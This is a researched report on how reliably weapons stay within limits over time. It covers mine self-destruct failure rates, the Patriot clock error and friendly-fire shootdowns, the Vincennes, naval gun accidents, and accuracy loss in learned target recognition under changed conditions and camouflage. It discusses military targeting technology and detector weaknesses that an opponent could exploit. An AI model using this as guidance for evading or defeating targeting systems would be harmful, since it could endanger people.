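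The best-known minefield of the First World War decayed quickly. In 1918 the American and British navies laid more than 70,000 mines between Scotland and Norway to trap German submarines. When minesweepers arrived a few months later, only 43% of the mines were still in working position, according to a 1934 article in the journal of the US Naval Institute, quoted by Merrill. Some of the others had exploded prematurely. Such losses make a minefield a poor barrier, but the remaining mines can sink ships for years.

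The firing mechanism explains part of this. The most common mine of the war had hollow horns on its case, each containing a glass tube of acid. When a ship broke the glass, the acid ran into an empty battery cell, which then produced the current for the detonator. The mine therefore had no charged battery to run down, and it could still fire as long as the glass and the case stayed intact. This suited navies that wanted a long-lasting barrier, but it endangered anyone who sailed there afterwards. The Cultural Heritage Agency of the Netherlands counts 148 ships hit by loose floating mines between May 1940 and August 1962, but does not separate wartime hits from peacetime ones.

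Mines are drifting again in the Black Sea. In March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Turkish and Romanian divers disposed of drifting mines off their coasts. Russia said that storms had torn Ukrainian mines loose, and Ukraine accused Russia of setting them adrift. Both countries inherited Soviet mines, so the type alone doesn't show who laid them. That September a drifting mine damaged a Romanian minesweeper, so at least one was still live after it came loose, in breach of the 1907 rule. Turkey, Romania and Bulgaria have run a joint mine-clearing force since 2024. No reliable public count shows how many mines broke loose or how many of those were still live.

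Strictly, the convention still covers only mines that explode on contact, not magnetic or acoustic ones. Letts (2014), in *Beyond Hague VIII*, writes that lawyers have drawn a broader principle from the convention and from custom, that a country must keep some control over its mines or be able to make them safe if it loses that control. Even before 1907, navies had mines they could control, connected by cable to the shore, where an observer decided when to fire. These worked well in harbours but were useless on the open sea. Bagby concluded that nobody had yet combined their safety with the simplicity of a contact mine.

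### Land mines that destroy themselves

States later agreed on numerical limits for how long some land mines may keep working. The United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* (1996) applies these limits to anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter, and to those that soldiers lay by hand outside fenced and guarded areas. At most 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that disables it when an essential part, such as a battery, runs down. After 120 days, at most one activated mine in a thousand may still work.

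If 10% of mines fail to self-destruct on time and the protocol allows only 0.1% of all mines to still work at 120 days, the backup can fail in at most 1% of the remaining mines (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001). The protocol requires scattered anti-vehicle mines to have a self-destruct or neutralising mechanism only "to the extent feasible", and it does not cover anti-ship mines at sea. It has been in force since December 1998 and has 106 parties, according to the United Nations.

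American self-destructing mines were supposed to be far better than this. A signal at launch starts the mine's clock. Once armed, the mine tests its own circuits, and about 0.5% fail the test and blow up at once. The rest destroy themselves when 80% to 100% of the set time has passed, so a mine set for four hours can go off between 3 hours 12 minutes and 4 hours after the clock starts. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a study by Congress's auditors, reports that the Pentagon had tested almost 67,000 such mines at a proving ground over 14 years and that none were left live at the end.

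American forces used about 118,000 of these mines in the 1991 Gulf War. If one in 10,000 had failed to self-destruct, as the Pentagon's figures implied, about 12 would have remained. But a contractor that cleared one of Kuwait's seven battlefield sectors reported finding 1,977 there.

| Figure | What it covers | Share that failed to self-destruct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1996 protocol | Activated anti-personnel mines, after 30 days | 10% at most |
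| US Army field manual, 1998 | Scattered mines | 2–5% |
| Pentagon programme office | Claimed reliability | 0.01% |
| Clearance in Kuwait | Mines found in one sector, as a share of all those used in the war | 1.7% |

The last figure is a minimum because it assumes that every mine fell in that one sector. If the other six had contained just as many leftover mines, the failure rate would have been about 12%. The true rate is probably between the two, and the Army's manual also gives a rate in that range.

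The Department of Defense rejected the study and said that it contained factual errors. One of its doubts about the contractor's data was reasonable. The contractor listed 746 anti-tank mines of a type fired by artillery, although American forces had reported firing only 432. Excluding that type, the contractor still found 1,046 of the 116,770 mines that aircraft dropped in the war, or 0.9%, which is 90 times the claimed rate. GAO noted that the department offered no battlefield figures of its own.

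Part of the gap may exist because the proving ground reported live mines, while the contractor reported every mine it found. A mine that never received its launch signal wouldn't arm or start its clock, so it would lie unexploded and unable to attack, but it could still kill someone who picked it up. A hard landing, soft sand or years in storage might also cause failures that are rare in a test, though the study does not report which happened in Kuwait.

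None of this proves that an American mine killed anyone after its set time. The services attributed no American casualties to their own mines, but they could not identify the mines or other munitions that caused 142 of their casualties. The leftover mines show that a time limit failed, but not how many breaches followed. The rate in Kuwait was worse than the Pentagon's claim, but it may well have met the standard that states adopted five years later.

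### Pigeons and dogs

Two wartime projects used animals for the job that image classifiers now do. In the early 1940s the American psychologist B. F. Skinner trained pigeons to peck at a picture of a target by rewarding them with grain. A lens in the nose of a glide bomb was to project the view ahead onto a screen in front of the bird. If the target moved off-centre, the pecks would follow it and the bomb would steer towards them. The US government funded the work until 1944 and the Navy briefly revived it after the war, but no pigeon ever guided a bomb in combat.

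Skinner planned to use three birds and let the majority decide. If each bird chose the wrong object 10% of the time and their errors were independent, at least two would be wrong together only 2.8% of the time. But birds that had learned from the same pictures would probably make some of the same mistakes, which a vote cannot correct. Most of the evidence that the system worked comes from tests in simulators and from Skinner, who had reason to present it well. We don't know how the pigeons would have coped with smoke or a similar-looking ship next to the target. A bomb without an engine can glide only so far from where an aircraft releases it, which would at least have limited how far from the release point the pigeons' errors could take it.

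The Soviet army sent trained dogs into battle. Its trainers fed dogs under tanks so that a hungry dog with explosives on its back would run under an enemy tank. The tank's hull would then push over a lever and set off the charge. In the usual account, some dogs in 1941 took fright at the gunfire and ran back to the Soviet trenches, and others ran to Soviet tanks. The usual explanation is that the dogs went by smell, and the army had trained them with its own diesel tanks, while German tanks ran on petrol.

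The story of the Soviet anti-tank dogs is poorly sourced, though it is popular in discussions of machine learning because it seems a clear case of distribution shift (a difference between training data and conditions of use). Soviet claims that dogs destroyed some 300 German tanks are hard to confirm, and so are the numbers in accounts of the dogs' failures. The claim that the dogs followed the smell of diesel to Soviet tanks is also doubtful, because most Soviet tanks in 1941 were older types with petrol engines. It is easier to believe that dogs trained in quiet conditions panicked under fire. If some did run to Soviet tanks, those attacks violated the order to destroy German ones, even though the dogs were doing what had earned them food in training.

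### Limits that need nothing to work

Designers could end a weapon's life by letting its battery run out or by fitting a self-destruct charge. A torpedo stops when its battery is empty. No part has to work, and a battery fault usually ends the run sooner. A self-destruct charge needs a clock and a detonator that still work at the end, so a fault in either leaves the weapon unexploded. The Pentagon claimed a failure rate of about one in 100,000 for dying batteries and one in 10,000 for self-destruct charges. An anchored sea mine had neither protection unless its designer added one, and the steel cable that kept it in its area rusted and chafed.

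A small electric drone has the better kind of limit built in, because it cannot search for longer than its battery lasts. A sentry gun on mains power has no such limit. The drone's warhead may remain dangerous after it lands, as the mines in Kuwait did.

Earlier weapons had no equivalent way to limit their targets. The Mark 24 torpedo came closest. Its designers used a pressure gauge to restrict its attacks by depth instead of trying to make it distinguish Allied propellers from German ones. This worked because the targets were underwater and the friendly ships were on the surface. No gauge can separate targets from civilians for a drone that hunts trucks on a road civilians also use.

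## Did automated air defences stay within limits in long use?

Automated air defences have mostly stayed within their limits, as far as anyone outside the armed forces can tell. Unlike torpedoes and mines, these missiles and guns stand ready for days or years beside their own crews, and often under the flight paths of friendly aircraft. Few failures are known, but some killed many people, and several happened after armies used a system in a way its designers had not planned for. Nobody can calculate the failure rate per hour of automatic operation, because armed forces rarely publish the hours.

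### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 soldiers and wounded 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. A battery of Patriots, the US Army's main air-defence missile, was guarding the nearby air base but did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

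When a Patriot radar first detects something that could be a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where the radar should next see it. The computer then processes only echoes from a small zone around that position, called the range gate. An echo inside the gate confirms that the object is moving like a Scud, and the battery can then track it and fire.

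The computer's clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the crew switched the system on. To convert the count into seconds, the program had to multiply it by one tenth, which has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals. The computer stored numbers in 24 bits and dropped the rest. GAO does not print the stored value, but its figures fit a tenth cut off after 23 binary places:

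838,860 / 8,388,608 ≈ 0.0999999046

Each tick of the clock therefore came out too short by about 0.000000095 seconds. With 36,000 ticks an hour, the error after h hours was

36,000 × h × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.0034 × h seconds.

The range gate was off by this error multiplied by the speed of the Scud. GAO gives these figures:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
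|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by half, which took about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100. (The distances imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres a second, whereas GAO's text gives 3,750 miles an hour, or about 1,680. At the lower speed the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, still far too much.)

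A slow clock alone should have done little harm, because the prediction needs only the time between two radar readings. If both times carry nearly the same error, subtracting one from the other removes it. The usual explanation is that programmers had put a more accurate time conversion into only some parts of the software, so the errors no longer cancelled.

The crew had not disobeyed any instruction about running time. Engineers had designed the Patriot to shoot at aircraft in Europe, moving often to avoid detection and running for only a few hours at each site. In Saudi Arabia the batteries stayed in place to guard bases and cities. The designers had assumed a limit on running time, but nothing in the machine enforced it or warned the crew when they passed it. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds.

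The Army learned of the fault two weeks before the attack. Israeli crews had attached data recorders to their Patriots, which American commanders declined to do because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. On 11 February the office in charge of the Patriot received the Israeli data, which showed a shift of 20% after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to time, so officials could have calculated that it would reach 50% after 20 hours, but they did not. They assumed that other crews did not run their batteries for that long. They wrote a correction, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The correction arrived in Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

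The Patriot failed to attack, so this was neither a breach nor an error within the limits. But if a drone's estimate of its position drifted in the same way, it could cause a breach, because the area where the drone would attack would gradually move away from the area it was permitted to attack in.

### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

A Patriot crew can choose semi-automatic mode, in which the system fires only if an operator approves, or automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years when he wrote *Patriot Wars* (2017). He traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Patriots work lower down, among aircraft, and Hawley says the Army's first guidance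 told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed because Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to approve each step.

Hawley heard of several close calls with friendly aircraft in 1991. The next year he wrote a paper warning the Army about its reliance on Patriot's automatic mode. The Army instead shortened the crews' training and staffed them with less experienced people.

On the night of 22 March 2003, two days after the invasion of Iraq began, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both men on board. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of the air force's board of inquiry, the Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radars. The Patriot's crew therefore believed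 a missile was heading towards them, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

The software classified an object by its flight path and by whether it replied to "identification friend or foe" (IFF), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code. Programmers had based the criteria on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than those Iraq was likely to have, so the criteria were very broad, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The jet's IFF equipment was faulty, probably because of a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, simpler kind of IFF, and its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew knew little about what else was in the air.

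The crew had learned to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it.

The board found that the crew had obeyed their rules of engagement. The rules allowed self-defence against anti-radiation missiles, so in those terms attacking a Tornado, which is an aircraft, was a breach. But the Tornado fit the target profile in the computer. The crew had only a minute and could not change that profile, but engineers could have tightened it before the war.

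After this accident, commanders wanted a further check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that no missile could launch until someone switched a launcher to ready. On 2 April, a Patriot radar reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the defence ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired at once. The interceptors, which carried their own seekers, found an American F/A-18 instead of a missile and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

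NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that two batteries had each reported an incoming missile. If interference disturbed both radars in the same way, the second report added almost no evidence, though it must have looked like confirmation.

Hawley's account is the most detailed public one, and he had access to the investigators. But he had predicted such accidents for 11 years, so he had some stake in this explanation. NBC News reports that the official summary does not explain why the batteries misidentified the jet. Hawley says an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order, which Hawley considered unfair. Ricks (2004) reports in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that in the end a military spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted.

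The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, reached conclusions similar to Hawley's. It described the Patriot's operation as "largely automatic" and said that crews had learned to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles at the areas the Patriots defended, and many friendly aircraft were in the air. The board was also puzzled that nobody had fixed the main IFF system, which had performed badly in many exercises. It recommended giving operators more control. Only a summary of its report is public.

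### One in five or one in a million

Unusually, the Defense Science Board's summary includes the figures needed to calculate failure rates. About 60 Patriot batteries took part in 30 days of war and engaged nine Iraqi missiles, while allied aircraft made 41,000 flights. The two accidents amount to one for every 4.5 missiles engaged, but one for every 20,500 allied flights.

| What one counts | Total | Aircraft wrongly shot down |
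|---|---|---|
| Engagements (nine missiles and two aircraft) | 11 | 1 in 5.5 |
| Days of operation, summed over all batteries | about 1,800 | 1 in 900 |
| Friendly flights | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Flights multiplied by batteries | about 2.5 million | 1 in 1.2 million |

The last row is only a rough guide to how many chances the system had to make a mistake, because no battery could detect every flight, though it could detect the same flight many times. Relative to that number of chances, the Patriot was extremely reliable, but nearly one in five of the targets it engaged was a friendly aircraft.

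The rate of wrong engagements per flight matters most to pilots. An officer deciding whether to allow a launch needs the rate per engagement, but that rate depends heavily on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and everything else had stayed the same, two wrong engagements out of 902 would have looked excellent. The Patriot's automatic mode suited a war with that many missiles, but the Army used it in a war with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every hostile missile.

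The Patriots did their main job well. The board counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. The record for 1991 is much less clear. Eight years after the war, *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) was still reviewing the dispute between two Army studies and two scientists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A failure rate per successful interception means little for 1991 because experts don't agree how many missiles the Patriots hit.

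Since 2003 the Army has taught crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script. He did not say how many mistakes or tests there were.

### When the data were right

On 3 July 1988, during a fight with Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a system that combines radar tracks, displays them to the crew and guides missiles. Its data on the airliner's height and speed were accurate, but the crew misread them. This was the opposite of the problem at the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado.

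The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the crew's memories with the ship's data tapes. Several sailors remembered an aircraft at about 7,800 feet and descending, and one put its speed at 445 knots. According to the tapes, the airliner was at almost 13,000 feet and still climbing, at 385 knots, when the ship fired its first missile.

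In radio warnings to the aircraft, the crew correctly gave its altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000, over about three minutes. Shortly afterwards, other sailors on the same ship reported that it was descending.

They were by then convinced that the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter. One operator had briefly received a military IFF code, but his equipment was still aimed at the airport after the airliner took off, so the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. Navy doctors suggested that the crew then experienced "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress distort new information to fit what they already believe. One officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be commercial. The captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand to acknowledge this, but he was busy with the gunboats and had less than four minutes between first hearing of the aircraft and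 deciding to fire. The large screens in front of him did not show altitude.

The investigating admiral concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. But an automatic system would not necessarily have spared the airliner. Aegis could not identify the type of an aircraft, as Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, stressed in his review. A system following a simple rule to attack any unidentified aircraft that approached the ship and ignored warnings would have destroyed the airliner too. Crowe doubted that the mistake about altitude was decisive, whereas General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report that the airliner was descending may have been pivotal.

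The military investigated itself and cleared the captain and crew, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. Iran did not supply the airliner's flight recorder. But there is little reason to doubt the finding about the tapes, because it embarrassed the Navy.

The Patriot crew in Kuwait trusted a wrong classification, and the crew of the *Vincennes* failed to check correct data. Telling crews to trust the machine more, or less, would prevent only one of these mistakes. (Experiments on automation bias test how people behave in such situations.)

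The Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* made a similar mistake in December 2024. It shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier it was protecting in the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second one, according to Seck's *Five minutes of chaos*. Both fliers in the downed jet survived. Janes reports that the Navy blamed several causes, including a lack of integrated training.

### Guns on ships

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that fires at missiles in the last seconds before they would hit a ship. It comes closer to a pure stimulus-response weapon, because in automatic mode it searches for, selects and fires at targets without an order for each one. The US Navy has used it since about 1980, and many other navies have bought it.

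On 4 June 1996 the Japanese destroyer *Yuugiri* used its Phalanx to shoot down an American A-6E that was towing a practice target during an exercise in the Pacific. The two crew members ejected, and the *Yuugiri* picked them up. People at first suspected a fault in the gun, according to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*. The Virginian-Pilot reported that a Japanese inquiry instead found that the gunnery officer had skipped a procedural safeguard by ordering fire before anyone had contacted the plane to confirm its position, and that it faulted the captain for not noticing.

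The Phalanx gun's own firing rule contributed more to two earlier accidents, though there is little public information about them. In October 1989, the Phalanx on USS *El Paso* hit a target drone in an exercise and reportedly fired again at the falling wreckage. Some of the rounds struck USS *Iwo Jima* and killed an officer. On 25 February 1991, the battleship *Missouri* released chaff, a cloud of reflective strips meant to distract missiles. The Phalanx on the frigate *Jarrett*, which was in automatic mode, fired at the chaff. A few rounds hit the *Missouri* but injured no one.

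Both incidents look like errors within the limits. Falling wreckage and drifting chaff apparently matched the target profile well enough, and the profile did not account for a friendly ship behind the target. More careful target identification would not have been enough to protect the *Iwo Jima*, because the drone had been a legitimate target a moment before.

### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, during an exercise at Lohatla in the Northern Cape, a South African anti-aircraft gun swung sideways and fired along the row of guns next to it, killing nine soldiers. The accident soon became a popular example of a robot weapon going out of control, partly because of early reports such as the Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007), which described a "computerised" gun firing hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty.

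The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, gave parliament a different account four days after the accident, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007). He said eight twin-barrelled Oerlikon guns stood 20 metres apart, firing at targets on the ground. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it. It then swung left, and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots. All the guns were in manual mode, with their barrels clamped in position. In electric mode, a computer would have kept the unclamped barrels within set boundaries.

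Lekota said the burst lasted an eighth of a second, which can't be right, because a barrel of this kind fires about nine rounds a second and would take about two seconds to fire 15 to 20. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) also gives two seconds, but for only eight shells.

A military board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure, a broken connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun. The police also cleared the software. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reports that ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins, and that the manufacturer had not told South Africa about a similar failure in another country.

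Richard Young, the head of a South African defence electronics company, was sure that someone had been negligent. He told Engelbrecht that the gun's end-stops, which physically keep a gun from turning beyond a set arc, seemed to be missing. He said they would also have cut the power to the mount. An opposition politician later raised a similar question about the pins that mark off the firing area. Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report* records his demand for the full report, which a later defence minister had confirmed was complete but had not published. The broken connection could explain the swing, and the missing end-stops could explain why it wasn't stopped, so the two explanations are compatible, but outsiders can't check either without the report.

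The accident was a breach of the area limit, but the gun did not choose a target, and it was not in its computer-controlled mode. It is therefore poor evidence about automatic targeting. It is better evidence about accident counts. The army had put these 48 guns into service in 1991, so by 2007 they had accumulated about 770 gun-years with, as far as is known, one fatal accident of this kind. That might have seemed reassuring, yet one gun in five had a sheared pin. (The older guns add an unknown amount of experience. South Africa reportedly bought 169 in 1963 and upgraded 48 of them, according to Engineering News' *SA air defence artillery to be upgraded by German group*.)

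### Sentry guns

If the border guns in South Korea and Israel fired on their own, they would be the best precedent for a learned weapon that stands guard for years. In 2010, South Korea tested the SGR-A1, a gun with cameras and software that detects people, in the demilitarised zone. Reports conflict on whether it has a mode for firing without a person, and its maker said at the time that people make the decision to fire. No reliable public figure exists for how many of these guns stayed at the border after the trial, or for how long.

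The maker of another South Korean gun, the Super aEgis II, told the BBC in 2015 that the gun's first version could fire automatically. Customers were afraid it would make a mistake and asked for safeguards, so the company added a step in which an operator must give permission to fire.

Since about 2008, Israel has had machine guns along the Gaza fence that soldiers aim and fire from control rooms, using video. On 7 October 2023 Hamas used small drones to attack the guns and their communications towers, and many of the guns were useless when its fighters crossed the fence. An automatic backup mode might have kept them firing, but a gun set to shoot at people could not have distinguished the attackers from the soldiers and fleeing residents who were moving through the same area for hours afterwards.

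People have therefore operated these guns by remote control for most of their time at the border. That record is some evidence of whether motors and cameras last outdoors, but very little evidence of how often the software would have picked the wrong person.

### Years in service and hours in automatic mode

The same problem affects the longer record of missiles and ship guns. Suppose that a navy has had 200 automatic guns for 40 years, or 8,000 gun-years. If crews switched them to automatic for 1% of that time, the automatic mode would have had only 80 gun-years of use. Crews are most likely to avoid that mode when friendly aircraft are near, so those 80 gun-years would leave out many of the hardest conditions. No public source gives the real percentage for the Phalanx or the Patriot. Public sources also leave out near misses, apart from stories like those Hawley heard in 1991.

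One can read the record favourably, because many countries have kept automatic air defences ready since the 1980s and outsiders know of few wrong attacks. Leaving such a system inactive can also lead to deaths. In May 1987, two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS *Stark* while its Phalanx gun was on standby, killing 37 sailors. The favourable reading is strongest for a ship in open water, because few harmless things fly straight at it at the speed of a missile, and its gun has to fire for only a few seconds.

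But the mistakes happened mostly in the short periods when crews used these systems in a crowded sky. The Patriot had been in service for 19 years when it shot down two friendly aircraft within two weeks. An average over all 19 years would have understated the risk to pilots over Iraq in those two weeks.

A single mistake can also kill hundreds of people. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems and their operators, examines *Vincennes* and several other cases. They include Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, shot down over Ukraine in 2014 with 298 people on board, and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, which Iranian missiles destroyed near Tehran in 2020, killing 176. With Iran Air 655 and the Siberian airliner of 2001, that makes 842 deaths in four shootdowns, so a low number of accidents is a poor guide to how many deaths to expect. People took part in the decision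 to fire in these cases, so the deaths cannot be attributed to machine error alone.

The missile system that shot down Flight 752 may also have been giving wrong positions without its crew noticing, as at Dhahran. Iranian investigators said that the crew had moved the system and failed to realign its radar, so an airliner that had just left Tehran seemed to be approaching from another direction. Canada and Ukraine found this explanation inadequate. If it is correct, the error came from moving the system, whereas the error at Dhahran came from running a system for a long time.

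After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18 in 2003, the US Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing, even in self-defence, without approval from its own controllers. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get approval, and Hawley thinks the order effectively took the Patriots out of the war. They did not shoot down any more friendly aircraft, and by luck Iraq had no more missiles for them to stop.

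## Does learned perception stay accurate as conditions and opponents change?

Learned perception usually gets worse when conditions differ from those in its training data, and in some recent experiments its accuracy fell by well over half. The air defences of the past few decades mostly avoided this problem, because a missile flying at a ship gives much the same radar echo in winter as in summer. A tank looks different when it is muddy, covered in snow, under a net or missing its turret, and the ground behind it changes too.

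### How a frozen model gets worse

A weapon's network normally stays fixed after training, but its accuracy can still fall, because accuracy is an average over whatever images the weapon happens to encounter. If a share w₁ of the images comes from one kind of condition and a share w₂ from another, and the network is right at rates a₁ and a₂ in them, then

accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network is right 90% of the time on bare ground and 50% of the time in snow. In October, when 5% of the images show snow, its accuracy is 88%. In January, when 80% do, it is 58%. Only the mix of images has changed. (The share of real targets can change as well, which alters the proportion of false alarms even at a constant threshold.)

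A new type of vehicle or a fresh coat of paint creates a condition in which nobody has tested the network. Sensor wear has a similar effect, because a scratched lens or a badly calibrated infrared sensor changes every image even if the scene is the same.

Retraining, by contrast, changes the network itself. Some of the rates a₁, a₂ and so on go up, and others may go down. Someone then has to find out what the new model does, whereas with a frozen model someone has to notice that the world has changed.

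Ordinary hot weather can make detection by thermal camera much less accurate, because the cameras pick out warm objects against cooler surroundings. *Real-time Deer Detection and Warning in Connected Vehicles via Thermal Sensing* (2025) reports that a system for warning drivers was more than 95% accurate in mild weather at distances up to 12 metres, and that fog and light rain made almost no difference. Above 32°C, its accuracy fell to 75–80%. False alarms rose from under 2% to 8–12%, mostly because of warm rocks beside the road. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) describes the same weakness in drone-detection software, whose error rate rose from 0.377 to 0.653 when a drone was about as warm as its background.

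Snow appears even more harmful in *WiSE-OD* (2025), where detectors scored between 66 and 82 on clean thermal images and between 8 and 15 on snowy ones. But software added the snow to those images, and real snow may affect a thermal camera quite differently.

A weapon can't be relied on to stop attacking in strange conditions, because the network's scores may not fall below the threshold. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental target recogniser that was right only about 25% of the time after a change of sensor and viewing angle. Its own confidence estimate was 90%, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

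### Scenery, angle and distance

This happens partly because a network learns whatever separates the categories in its training images, which need not be the object itself. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) tested this on radar images. For more than 25 years, researchers have measured progress on a public American collection of images of ten military vehicles, and networks now identify about 99% of the images correctly. Shaya blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained a network on the remaining narrow frame of ground. The network still named the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The training and test images share the same ground, a flaw other researchers pointed out two decades earlier.

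Shaya used a newer collection, with 40 models of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scenery, to test the effect of changing the ground. The network trained on images from sandstone and bare soil. It identified 96.8% of further images from those two settings, but only 22.8% of images from a factory, a city and woodland. When Shaya trained and tested it on the vehicle alone, accuracy in the other three settings rose to 30.8%. The background had therefore contributed to the errors, but removing it recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy.

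Accuracy also depends on how steeply the radar looks down. Shaya varied this angle while keeping the amount of training data constant. A network trained at a single angle was right 83–89% of the time at that angle. Across all the combinations of angles, average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° from the test angle, 39% when it was 30° away and 26% when it was 45° away. Adding training angles did not help unless one of them was closer to the test angle.

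In these tests, the network had to identify the exact model of vehicle out of 40, which is more than most weapons need. Confusing two makes of lorry does no harm if both are off the target list. The dangerous mistake is labelling a civilian vehicle as military, and Shaya's newer collection can't be used to measure that because it contains no military vehicles. The 22.8% therefore doesn't estimate how often a weapon would hit the right target. But anyone who saw only the 96.8% would have badly overestimated how well the network would do elsewhere.

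It is unclear how far bigger models would solve this. A model that had already learned from about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more than Shaya's first network did, and its accuracy in new scenery was 16.8%. *SULAND v2* (2026), which tests software for spotting small landmines, also finds that larger models do not consistently keep more of their accuracy on new terrain, and that the models rank differently there. But *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) compared general-purpose image models on 18 types of military vehicle behind simulated rain and snow, and found that the larger models in each family stayed more accurate. The largest had almost two billion adjustable numbers, which is a lot for the computer in a cheap drone.

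*YOLOatr* (Safdar, Akram and colleagues, 2025) tested how distance affects a detector's accuracy, using US Army thermal video of a tank, an armoured vehicle, a pickup and a sports utility vehicle driving in circles in a desert. A detector trained on images from 1 to 2.5 kilometres away scored 99.6 out of 100 at those distances and 37.7 at 3 kilometres. The score is mean average precision, which rewards finding and naming objects correctly and penalises false detections, so it is not a percentage of right answers. The 99.6 probably overstates the detector's accuracy, because the test images seem to come from the same one-minute videos as the training images, and neighbouring frames are almost identical.

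At 3 kilometres, the detector scored 62 on tanks, the easiest target, and 16 on pickups, the hardest. Only 28% of the objects it labelled as pickups were pickups. A drone can avoid this problem if its decision rule requires it to fly closer before deciding, but there is no such easy remedy for a change of season.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, comes closest to combat conditions. The researchers cut 289 pictures of vehicles out of three public videos from Ukraine and used a general image model to sort the vehicles by function, such as military truck or self-propelled artillery. The model was right 81% of the time in the first video, 45% in the second and 88% in the third, and the researchers link the differences to video quality. Frames from one video tend to show the same few vehicles, so one or two that are hard to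 classify may account for much of the low score in the second video. A drone that came across those vehicles in combat could still misclassify them.

### Camouflage and deception

An opponent can cause such changes on purpose. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage, and tested it on 303 photographs of camouflaged ones. They then used an AI image editor to add camouflage to the training photographs, and trained the detector again on a mix of the original and edited photographs.

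| Test photographs | Score of the original detector | Score after retraining with edited photographs |
|---|---|---|
| No camouflage | 86.6 | 87.7 |
| All camouflage | 56.8 | 69.9 |
| Foliage | 54.1 | 74.2 |
| Netting | 60.4 | 74.8 |
| Multispectral covers, which also work against infrared | 75.4 | 70.9 |

Most of the photographs were close-ups that clearly showed a vehicle. The detector had difficulty telling the types apart, so a weapon that attacks every kind of armoured vehicle would probably be less affected. But the types included the Leopard 2, which Ukraine uses, and the T-90, which Russia uses, so either army's weapon could hit its own side if it confused the two.

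Adding an infrared camera helps detect vehicles camouflaged with paint and branches, because their engines and exhausts stay warm. According to *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026), special coatings and ways of managing heat can reduce this advantage.

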